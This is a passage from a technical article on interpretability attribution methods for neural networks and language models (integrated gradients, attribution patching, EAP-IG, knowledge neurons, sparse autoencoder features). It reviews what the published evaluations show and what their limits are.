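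The same change makes GIM a doubtful estimate of what patching one head would do. In Zhang and Wang's tests on the five most important heads, GIM was significantly less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the names task in GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. But in a smaller comparison of heads of all sizes in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang accept that their main test isn't evidence against using GIM to find circuits, because it measures something else.

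| Goal | Suitable method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen all components quickly | Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Avoid missing important components | AtP\*, then patching the top candidates | About one extra backward pass per layer, plus the patching |
| Find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour | EAP-IG, RelP or GIM | About five times attribution patching for EAP-IG |
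| Estimate the sizes of many separate effects | Second-order correction or Guided-AP | About three times attribution patching, or a few hundred exact measurements per layer |
| Establish the effect of one component | Activation patching | One extra forward pass |

Gradient estimates help researchers narrow down billions of candidates. To support a claim that a particular head or neuron affects the output, a researcher can patch it directly, which takes less compute than correcting its estimate and leaves no approximation error.

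## Whether a neuron is the right thing to score

The fourth premise in the argument from scores to causes is that a neuron is a meaningful part of the computation. Patching a neuron shows how it affects the output, but doesn't test this premise. Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden units, in which case the scores depend on which network we have.

### The same function with different scores

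Suppose a layer has activations $h = (1, 1)$, the baseline is zero and the output is $G = h_1 + h_2$. Layer integrated gradients gives the units scores of $1$ and $1$. Now rotate the layer's coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new activations are $(\sqrt2, 0)$. If we also change the next layer's weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, the output is $\sqrt2\, u_1$, which equals $h_1 + h_2$ for every input. The scores are now $2$ and $0$.

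Ablation can't show which scores are right, because the scores exactly match the effects of removal in both networks. Setting either $h_1$ or $h_2$ to zero lowers the output by $1$, setting $u_1$ to zero lowers it by $2$, and setting $u_2$ to zero doesn't change it.

A unit's score can change even if its activation doesn't. Let $u_1 = h_1$ and $u_2 = 3h_1 + h_2$, so that $G = u_2 - 2u_1$. The activations are $(1, 4)$ and the scores are $-2$ and $4$. The first unit still equals $h_1$ on every input, but its score has gone from $1$ to $-2$. The score changed because it depends on the effect of changing one unit while the others stay fixed, and the other unit is now $3h_1 + h_2$ instead of $h_2$.

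Implementation invariance is the axiom that networks computing the same function get the same scores. It applies to input scores because both networks have the same inputs, but it does not extend to hidden units, which can differ between the networks. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their path form of conductance inherits the axiom from integrated gradients, and *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) cites it before extending integrated gradients to neurons. For hidden layers, only a weaker version holds, in which two networks give a layer the same scores if they have the same activations there and their later layers compute the same function of those activations.

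### Where neurons are special and where they are not

In a layer with an elementwise nonlinearity, meaning a function such as ReLU that acts on each unit separately, the neurons are more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose a network applies ReLU to two values and adds the results. The input $(1, -1)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, which sums to $1$, and $(-1, -1)$ becomes $(0, 0)$, which sums to $0$. If we rotate the inputs clockwise by 45 degrees before the ReLU, they become $(0, -\sqrt2)$ and $(-\sqrt2, 0)$, and the ReLU turns both into $(0, 0)$. Any later weights then give the same output for both inputs, so the rotated network can't compute the original function.

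Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function. The neuron's activation doubles and its internal influence halves, but its scores under conductance, layer integrated gradients and gradient times activation stay the same because the doubling and halving cancel.

The reply fails for a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so we can rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the matrices. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) did this to a language model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that doesn't depend on the coordinates. The rotations changed its test loss much less than retraining it from a different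 random start would. A score for a single coordinate of the residual stream is therefore as arbitrary as the scores in the rotation example.

In trained models, though, some coordinates stand out. In a typical layer of the unrotated model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Elhage and colleagues suspected the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. When they built fixed rotations into the model before training, it learned just as well and the residual stream had no unusual coordinates. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no unusual coordinates in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. So a coordinate can stand out because of how the training algorithm works, even though the model could do the same computation without any coordinate standing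 out.

### Splitting a neuron in two

Splitting a neuron changes the scores, even in a ReLU network. If we replace a neuron with two copies that each have the original incoming weights and half the outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Each copy has the same activation as the original but half the gradient, so it gets half the score.

This matters when researchers keep only the highest-scoring neurons. Suppose two neurons each score $1$, and we keep every neuron with at least 20% of the maximum score. If we split one into six copies, each copy scores $1/6$, or about 17% of the maximum. We would discard all six, although together they contribute as much as the neuron we keep.

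Exact copies are probably rare in trained networks, but other kinds of redundancy occur. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work that found separate sets of neurons, each able to express the same fact. These resemble the OR gate above more than the split neuron, because removing one set may have no effect.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as the text being in French) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks, and showed that a network can compute with features while they are in superposition. The paper also studied superposition in layers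 where the nonlinearity makes the neurons a special set of coordinates, and even there a neuron can have more than one meaning.

For example, a layer with two units whose activations can be negative has room for three features:

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To read out a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and applies a ReLU. If only $B$ is present, the dot products are $-\tfrac12$, $1$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If $A$ and $B$ are both present, each gets a value of only $\tfrac12$, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together.

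With a baseline of zero, the units score $1/4$ and $3/4$ when $B$ is present and the target is the readout for $B$. They get the same scores when $C$ is present and the target is the readout for $C$. The second unit is the more important one both times, although the network is representing $B$ in one case and $C$ in the other. The scores are exact shares of the output, but we can't use them to tell which feature the unit was helping to represent.

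### Knowledge neurons

The dispute over "knowledge neurons" shows how much people can read into a high score. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons with which BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, expresses facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". For a neuron with activation $\bar w$, let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's value is $w$. Their score is

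$$\bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

As written, the formula in "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" changes only one neuron at a time, so the score is exactly the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, so scoring each neuron separately with 20 steps on nine prompts would take 6.6 million passes per fact. The paper reports an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, which seems too short for that many passes. The code probably changed a whole layer at once, which gives layer integrated gradients instead.

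They selected the neurons for each fact as follows:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for the fact.
2. Score the neurons on each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons with more than 20% of the maximum score.
4. Keep the neurons that more than 70% of the prompts have in common, adjusting this percentage for each type of fact until the average is between two and five neurons.

This gave 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The last step forces that number to be small, so it isn't evidence that BERT stores facts in a few neurons. A more informative result is that facts of different types, such as a capital city and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

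Dai and colleagues then changed the neurons they had found. For comparison, they zeroed and doubled neurons selected by activation alone and rewrote the weights of random neurons.

| Change | Result for knowledge neurons | Result for comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | Probability of correct answer falls 29% | Falls 1.5% |
| Double activations | Probability rises 31% | Falls 1.3% |
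| Rewrite output weights to insert a new answer | New answer comes first for 34.4% of facts | 0% |

The first two results are good evidence that these neurons affect the answer, but the third is weaker evidence that they store the fact. The edit subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's output weights and added eight times the new answer's embedding. This would make any neuron active on the prompt push the model towards the new answer, whatever the neuron did before. Editing random neurons may have failed just because they were inactive, so equally active neurons would have been a better comparison.

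#### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". They concluded that the neurons hold patterns of which words occur together, not knowledge of facts or grammar.

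Turning the neurons off reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word, so the rest of the network can usually make the right choice without them, though they may still contribute to it. I find the other result more damaging to the idea of knowledge neurons. If the method finds similarly small groups of neurons for facts and for grammar, finding a small group isn't evidence that the group contains a fact.

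#### Different wording, different neurons

If a few neurons stored a fact, the method should find the same ones however we phrase the question. For each fact, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, calculated the share of neurons found for any wording that were found for more than one. They called the fact inconsistent if this share was below a threshold. In LLaMA3-8b, three versions of the method all classified 77% of facts as inconsistent.

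The 77% depends on the threshold, but the overlap was small everywhere. Dai and colleagues' method gave an average share of 3% for inconsistent facts and only 16% for consistent ones. The fourth step above discards neurons that appear for only a few wordings, which hides this variation.

Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts, this hardly affected the model's answers to other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings worked better, but it doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

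#### Routing or storage?

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tested the method on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons scored in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons control how the layer adjusts a prediction that attention has already supplied. On this view, they score highly because they influence many answers, not because they store any of them.

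If a neuron's score equals the drop in probability from removing only that neuron, removing one neuron with a positive score can't raise the probability. The rise probably came from interactions among the 20 neurons, or from a ranking that ignored the sign of the scores. The test covers one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same explanation applies to BERT.

Recent evidence also suggests that some neurons are quite specific. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond selectively to one person or thing. Multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and recalled facts about other entities. Activating the neuron, usually just one, could restore the knowledge in tests that used the wrong neuron as a control. A negative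 multiple is a larger change than removal, so the first result may exaggerate the neuron's normal role. The controls still make this better evidence of specificity than a high score. These neurons may identify who or what the text is about, while the facts are stored elsewhere.

Researchers still select neurons with the 2021 method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make the model less biased. This can work even if the neurons don't store that knowledge, as long as strengthening them has the desired effect.

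### Sparse autoencoder features as units

If features are directions and not neurons, it makes sense to score directions. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for doing this when studying how models represent facts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + e.$$

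Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For any one input, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Gradient times activation for a feature is

$$f_i\, (\nabla G \cdot d_i),$$

and attribution patching uses the same gradient. If we rotate the layer and the dictionary together, the dot product stays the same, and so does the score. In the three-feature example, a dictionary of the three directions gives $B$ a score of $1$ when $B$ is present and gives $A$ and $C$ zero, which is what we would want.

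#### Do the scores predict steering?

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested scores for sparse autoencoder features against interventions. They used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features and a set of short movie reviews. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the features whether a review was positive. They then scored each feature by its contribution to each classifier's output, averaged over 2,000 reviews.

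To measure causal effects, they increased one feature at a time at the last word in GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They did this for 116 features that the linear classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these effects. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

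| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and integrated gradients (identical here) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Classifier's weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times change from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP and integrated gradients weakly predicted the size of the interventions' effects and didn't significantly predict their direction. For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the interventions. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies causes.

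For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 test reviews and in 100 comparison reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. This is why the average scores failed to predict direction, while the weight alone predicted it fairly well. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features one at a time, scores for individual sentences also did better than averaged scores, but their correlation with direction was still only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

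A more general limitation is that the scores measure a neuron's importance to the classifier, while the interventions measure its effect on GPT-2's own output. Like any probe, a classifier may rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use. The weak correlations are a good reason not to treat classifier-based scores as causal, but they don't show how well integrated gradients would do if the target were GPT-2's own preference.

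#### Problems that features bring

A sparse autoencoder adds its own approximation. Suppose the activations are $(1, 1)$, the output is $h_1 + h_2$ and the autoencoder reconstructs $(0.8, 0.9)$. The reconstruction accounts for only $1.7$ of the output of $2$, and the remaining $0.3$ comes from the error $e$, which has no interpretation. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each edited run with an unedited run that also went through the autoencoder, so that reconstruction error wouldn't count as an effect of steering. This is a sensible control, but both runs use reconstructed activations, so the study measured effects in a slightly altered GPT-2.

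The dictionary also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as how many features the dictionary has. If it contains the same direction twice, each copy can get half the activation and score, just as with split neurons. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features. In the same research, autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on some tests, including one that edited the model's behaviour. So success on such a test isn't enough to show that the features are the units the model computes with.

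Madsen and colleagues, who work for a company that develops an alternative, propose building the units into the model during training. Steerling-8B computes each word's score as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder, so the contributions are exact by design. But a concept's name can still be incomplete. They give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader who relied on the label would misunderstand why.

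## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

Researchers test attribution scores in several ways, and a method can pass one test and fail another. Some tests check only whether the scores depend on the network or stay steady under noise. Others compare the scores with a known answer or with the effects of interventions. These tests are more informative but apply to fewer networks.

### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

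Captum includes two metrics for checking scores. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of random changes to the input. As Kokhlikyan and colleagues define it, for scores $\Phi$ and a random change $I$,

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the drop in output that the scores predict when we subtract $I$ from the input, and the bracket is the drop that actually occurs. Zero is the best possible value.

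This version suits scores that act like slopes. Integrated gradients normally already include the change from the baseline, so $I$ becomes a list of ones and zeros, with ones marking the features that return to their baseline values. The prediction is then the sum of those features' scores. To test a hidden layer, we can treat the later layers as the model and the activations as its input.

In the main example, where the output is $h_1 h_2$ and both activations go from $0$ to $1$, the squared errors are:

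| What returns to baseline | Layer integrated gradients | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | $1/4$ | $0$ |
| Both units | $0$ | $1$ |

If the test changes $h_1$ alone, $h_2$ alone and both together equally often, layer integrated gradients has an infidelity of $1/6$ and gradient times activation has $1/3$. If more than 80% of the trials change a single unit, gradient times activation has the lower infidelity. A low infidelity therefore supports a score only for the kind of change the user sampled.

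Infidelity also depends on the size of the changes to the input, and small changes can bring it close to zero even when the scores are wrong. Kokhlikyan and colleagues scored the words of six short film reviews with integrated gradients, using random noise of size 0.03, and the infidelity was 0.00 for every review. Suppose the output rises one for one with a single input, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. A score of zero would be completely wrong, but its infidelity would be only $0.0009$, which also rounds to 0.00. The infidelity of all-zero scores is worth computing first, because it shows how much change in the output there was to predict.

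Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores can change when the input barely does:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\Phi(x)\|}.$$

Captum estimates the maximum from random points near the input, so it can miss the point with the largest value. In the film reviews, the values were between 0.02 and 0.05.

A high max-sensitivity may be a sign of noisy scores, but a low one doesn't show that they are correct. A method that gave every unit the same score on every input would get a perfect $0$. Exact scores can also have a high max-sensitivity. If the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y$ goes from $1.01$ to $1.02$, the output doubles from $0.01$ to $0.02$, and so does the correct score. The max-sensitivity for a radius of $0.01$ is then $1$.

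### Randomising the weights

For several years, the best-known test was to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized an image classifier layer by layer, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the importance maps at each stage. Some methods' maps hardly changed when the layers near the output became random, so those maps could not have depended much on what those layers had learned.

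Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the task confounds this test. If the informative part of every image is in the same place, two very different networks can produce similar maps even if the method is sound. In 2023, Binder and colleagues objected that noisy, uninformative maps pass easily because they change regardless of what happens to the network. They also argued that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers' activations intact, so a channel with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the output.

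This last objection applies to hidden units. Suppose two units have activations $10$ and $0.1$, and we replace the later layers with a weighted sum whose weights are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Gradient times activation gives scores of $\pm 10$ and $\pm 0.1$. The ranking by absolute score is the same for every choice of weights, even though the scores are exactly right for each network.

For hidden-layer scores, the test mainly catches methods that don't use the later layers at all, such as raw activation, whose score wouldn't change. Comparing signed scores before and after randomization makes the test a little stronger, because random weights should at least scramble the signs.

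### Networks with a known answer

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set every network weight by hand so that they would know which atoms should score highest. They built 14 networks that read a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. Each network detects one arrangement of atoms, called a motif, and made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. If an attribution method scores an atom outside the motif higher than one inside it, the method is at fault, because the network's rule is known.

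They tried two output stages. One returns $1$ when the motif is present and $0$ when it is absent. With this stage, integrated gradients did best of the seven methods tested, while plain gradients and gradient times input failed because the output saturates. Integrated gradients still ranked atoms wrongly in about 15% of molecules for the motif called Pattern 4 and in two molecules for Pattern 5.

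The errors come from the path. Part of the Pattern 4 network checks whether a nitrogen atom has four carbon neighbours. Each neighbour sends a message that is the product of three numbers, one for the carbon, one for the nitrogen and one for the bond. All three are $1$ in a real molecule. On the path from a baseline of zeros, all three are $\alpha$, so the unit that counts the neighbours has activation

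$$\max(4\alpha^3 - 3,\; 0).$$

This stays at $0$ until $\alpha$ reaches about $0.91$ and then climbs steeply to $1$. During the climb, every one of the four carbons has a positive slope, including a carbon that isn't part of the motif. If this unit were the output, each carbon would score

$$\int_{0.91}^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha \approx \frac1{12}.$$

Deleting the extra carbon from the real molecule doesn't change the network's output, because the network has separate units for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours. But at intermediate strengths of that carbon, the output drops to $0$. Integrated gradients correctly adds up how the output changes for molecules with partial atoms, although no such molecules exist. The third premise fails because the network never had to produce sensible outputs for those inputs.

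Matuszek and colleagues then built a second network for another motif that gives the same answers on real molecules but passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. In their example, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in the first network and spread the scores across the molecule in the second. This is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, because these two differ on inputs along the integration path.

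The tests score input atoms, not hidden units, but conductance follows the same path and should be vulnerable to the same problem. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often the problem occurs in trained networks, and they advise against using their results as a ranking.

MIB, the language-model benchmark mentioned above, includes a test closer to hidden-unit scores. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen in advance to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured the probability that an edge from the circuit outranks an edge from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71. The variant that moves a whole layer's activations along a straight line did best, at 0.81.

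Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the score may be low because exact patching takes so much computation that they had to use fewer examples. But noise from a small sample should pull the score towards 0.5, and 0.28 is far below that, so the cause is probably more systematic. One possibility is that edges with negative effects ended up at the bottom of the ranking.

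### Scoring whole circuits

Most of MIB uses ordinary trained models, where nobody knows the true circuit, and scores a ranking by how well the circuits built from it work. The four tasks are completing the sentences with two names, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

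For each method, Mueller and colleagues built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Everything outside the circuit took its value from a contrasting prompt. They then calculated

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is the difference in score between the correct answer and the contrasting prompt's answer. A circuit with $f = 1$ behaves like the whole model on this measure, and one with $f = 0$ does no better than having no circuit.

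Two numbers summarize $f$ across circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and CMD is the area between that curve and $1$. When $f$ is above $1$, say $1.4$, the circuit has left out components that work against the answer, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CPR is therefore better for finding the components that help, and CMD for reproducing the whole model, including the components that work against the answer.

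Here are some of the CMD results, where lower is better and random circuits score about 0.7:

| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG | Whole-layer variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
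| Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average by both measures. For CMD, its lead over plain EAP is small, with EAP-IG averaging 0.068 and EAP 0.075 across all 11 combinations of task and model. Without the names task in Qwen, EAP would be slightly ahead. The whole-layer variant found the known circuit best but did worst on the science questions, so success on a planted circuit doesn't guarantee success on a harder task.

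Small circuits also have very little effect on CMD. It is an area over the proportion of edges, so half of the range it covers consists of circuits that contain more than half the model's edges. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would still score below 0.02. Someone who wants a circuit small enough to study should look at the results for individual circuit sizes.

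The replacement values matter at least as much as the choice between EAP and EAP-IG. When Mueller and colleagues calculated EAP scores for GPT-2 with average activations instead of the contrasting prompt's activations, CMD on names rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The evaluation also uses contrasting prompts, so the contrasting-prompt scores did better partly because they matched the test. Still, scores calculated with one kind of replacement may mislead someone who then intervenes with another.

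*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved on the original methods by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP on MIB in place of the usual gradients. It also notes that MIB's circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so a method's rank there may not carry over to neurons.

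MIB's second track tests what a component represents, which importance scores can't show. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features hold the carried digit in addition. The researcher gives the model $17 + 25$ but replaces those features' values with their values from a run on $30 + 47$, where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer $32$ instead of $42$. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons on this track. The method that did best used the hypothesis to guide its search for suitable directions.

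### Comparing rankings with interventions

The most direct way to test a ranked list of units is to change the units and check whether the effects match the ranking. The ablation studies from 2018 and 2022 did this for filters and neurons, and several recent studies do it for larger parts of a network.

Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, tested scores for whole layers in three image classifiers. The score of a layer was the sum of the absolute layer integrated gradients of its units, with a baseline of zero. Vessio then masked one layer at a time, measured the fall in confidence and calculated the rank correlation between scores and falls for each image. The averages were:

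| Score | Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers | CIFAR-10, 3 layers | Artworks, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Fixed weights, the same for every image | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

The correlations near 0.9 are weaker evidence than they seem. Three layers have only six possible orders, and on CIFAR-10 one fixed order did as well as integrated gradients because the last layer nearly always mattered most. The Fashion-MNIST result is stronger evidence because a fixed order did poorly there.

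The drop to 0.43 on artworks may partly be because the scores are absolute values, while the measured falls in confidence keep their sign. A layer that hurts the prediction can therefore have a high score even though removing it raises confidence. Removing a randomly chosen layer lowered confidence for only 64% of the artworks, which suggests that such layers were common.

The best method also depends on what the ranking is for. Integrated gradients had a slightly higher correlation on artworks than gradient times activation, but removing the layer it ranked highest lowered confidence by 0.47, compared with 0.57 for the layer that gradient times activation ranked highest. These classifiers have an unusual output stage that takes input directly from every layer, so the results may not apply to networks in which early layers affect the output only through later ones.

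#### Direct contributions are not total effects

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found no useful agreement between attribution and patching in two reward models, which are language models that give an answer a single score and help train other models. The average rank correlation between the two methods was $-0.26$ in one model and $-0.03$ in the other. The last few MLP layers dominated the attributions, while early layers often dominated the patching results.

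We can learn little about integrated gradients from this result because Nadaf's attribution, unlike integrated gradients, covers only each component's direct effect on the final score and leaves out its effect through later components. Suppose an early unit has activation $y_1 = 1$, a later unit computes $y_2 = 3y_1$, and the output is $y_2$. The direct contributions are $0$ and $3$, but removing either unit lowers the output by $3$. Gradient times activation is $3$ for both. Early layers affect the output mostly through later layers, so one would expect the pattern Nadaf found.

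The patching results may also be unreliable. Nadaf patched only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model. In the helpfulness example, replacing the first MLP layer's output changed the score by 30, although the average gap between a good and a bad answer was only 6.4. Replacing every layer's output would change the score by exactly the gap between that pair's scores. A change of 30 therefore suggests that the patch put the model in a state that neither answer produces.

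#### Agreement at the top of the list

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested a method that includes indirect effects. The method sends the direction that favours the correct word backwards through the model, using simplified versions of the nonlinear steps. They compared its scores with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 prompts that each contained two names.

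The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a clear causal effect, but only 0.39 across all heads. About 900 heads had almost no effect, and their order is mostly noise. The higher correlation shows that the method orders important heads well once patching has identified them. A user who has only the scores doesn't know which heads those are, so the overlap between the two top-20 lists is more informative. It was 70%, so the method's list missed six of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

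Jantsch and colleagues also switched components off in order of their scores, or switched everything off and then switched the highest-scoring components back on. On factual prompts, their method clearly beat attribution patching. On the name prompts, it did slightly better than attribution patching but worse than ranking attention heads by activation size, which doesn't use the target. A new method should have to beat simple rankings like this one before its results count as evidence for the theory behind it.

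Restoring a very small share of the components raised the probability of the correct name to more than 140% of its normal value. Adding more components lowered it again, because some of the later ones worked against the correct answer. This overshoot improves the CPR score but worsens the CMD score.

### Do the scores stay the same?

A ranking can match interventions on one set of prompts and still poorly describe how the model does a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. It tested EAP and its variants, including EAP-IG, and traced their instability to three sources. Importance varies from prompt to prompt, even when exact interventions measure it. Researchers average it over a limited number of prompts, then keep only the units above a cut-off.

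Because of the cut-off, a tiny difference in scores can change which edges are included in the circuit. Suppose two edges have true average scores of $0.50$ and $0.49$, and each varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of $0.2$. If the circuit has room for only one of them, about 36% of studies using 100 prompts would keep the weaker edge. Changes in edges near the cut-off are less worrying than changes in the circuit's core, but the stability measures in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* don't distinguish the two because they treat all edges as equally important.

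Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits are consistent across prompts and specific to a task. They used six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of units, and they defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half the prompts. These are the results for EAP-IG:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
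|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific. For example, removing the circuit for addition hurt other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. If removing those blocks ruins every task, no circuit that contains them can look specific, even if its heads are. Li and Subramani found one clear exception, in which removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks.

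Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were specific to their task, but very few of the neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Switching to sparse autoencoder features didn't solve this in the one model where Li and Subramani tried it, because the features behaved much like neurons.

The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had a larger overlap (0.56) than the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task (0.23). Overlap here is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. A circuit can therefore reflect the method that found it more than the task it is supposed to explain.

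One response is to look for what different wordings have in common. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) average gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, then search for directions that many prompts share. Their method needs no contrasting prompts, and on twelve tasks in two small models it did about as well as the EAP methods or better. A simpler version of this idea is to score several paraphrases and check which units stay near the top.

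### A checking procedure for PyTorch users

The following steps assume that the user has chosen a target and wants to claim that certain units in one layer affect it. They progress from quick checks of the arithmetic to direct tests of that causal claim.

1. **Check that the integral has converged.** Put the model in evaluation mode, request the convergence delta, and check that each score stays the same when you double `n_steps`. If connections bypass the layer, rely on the second check.

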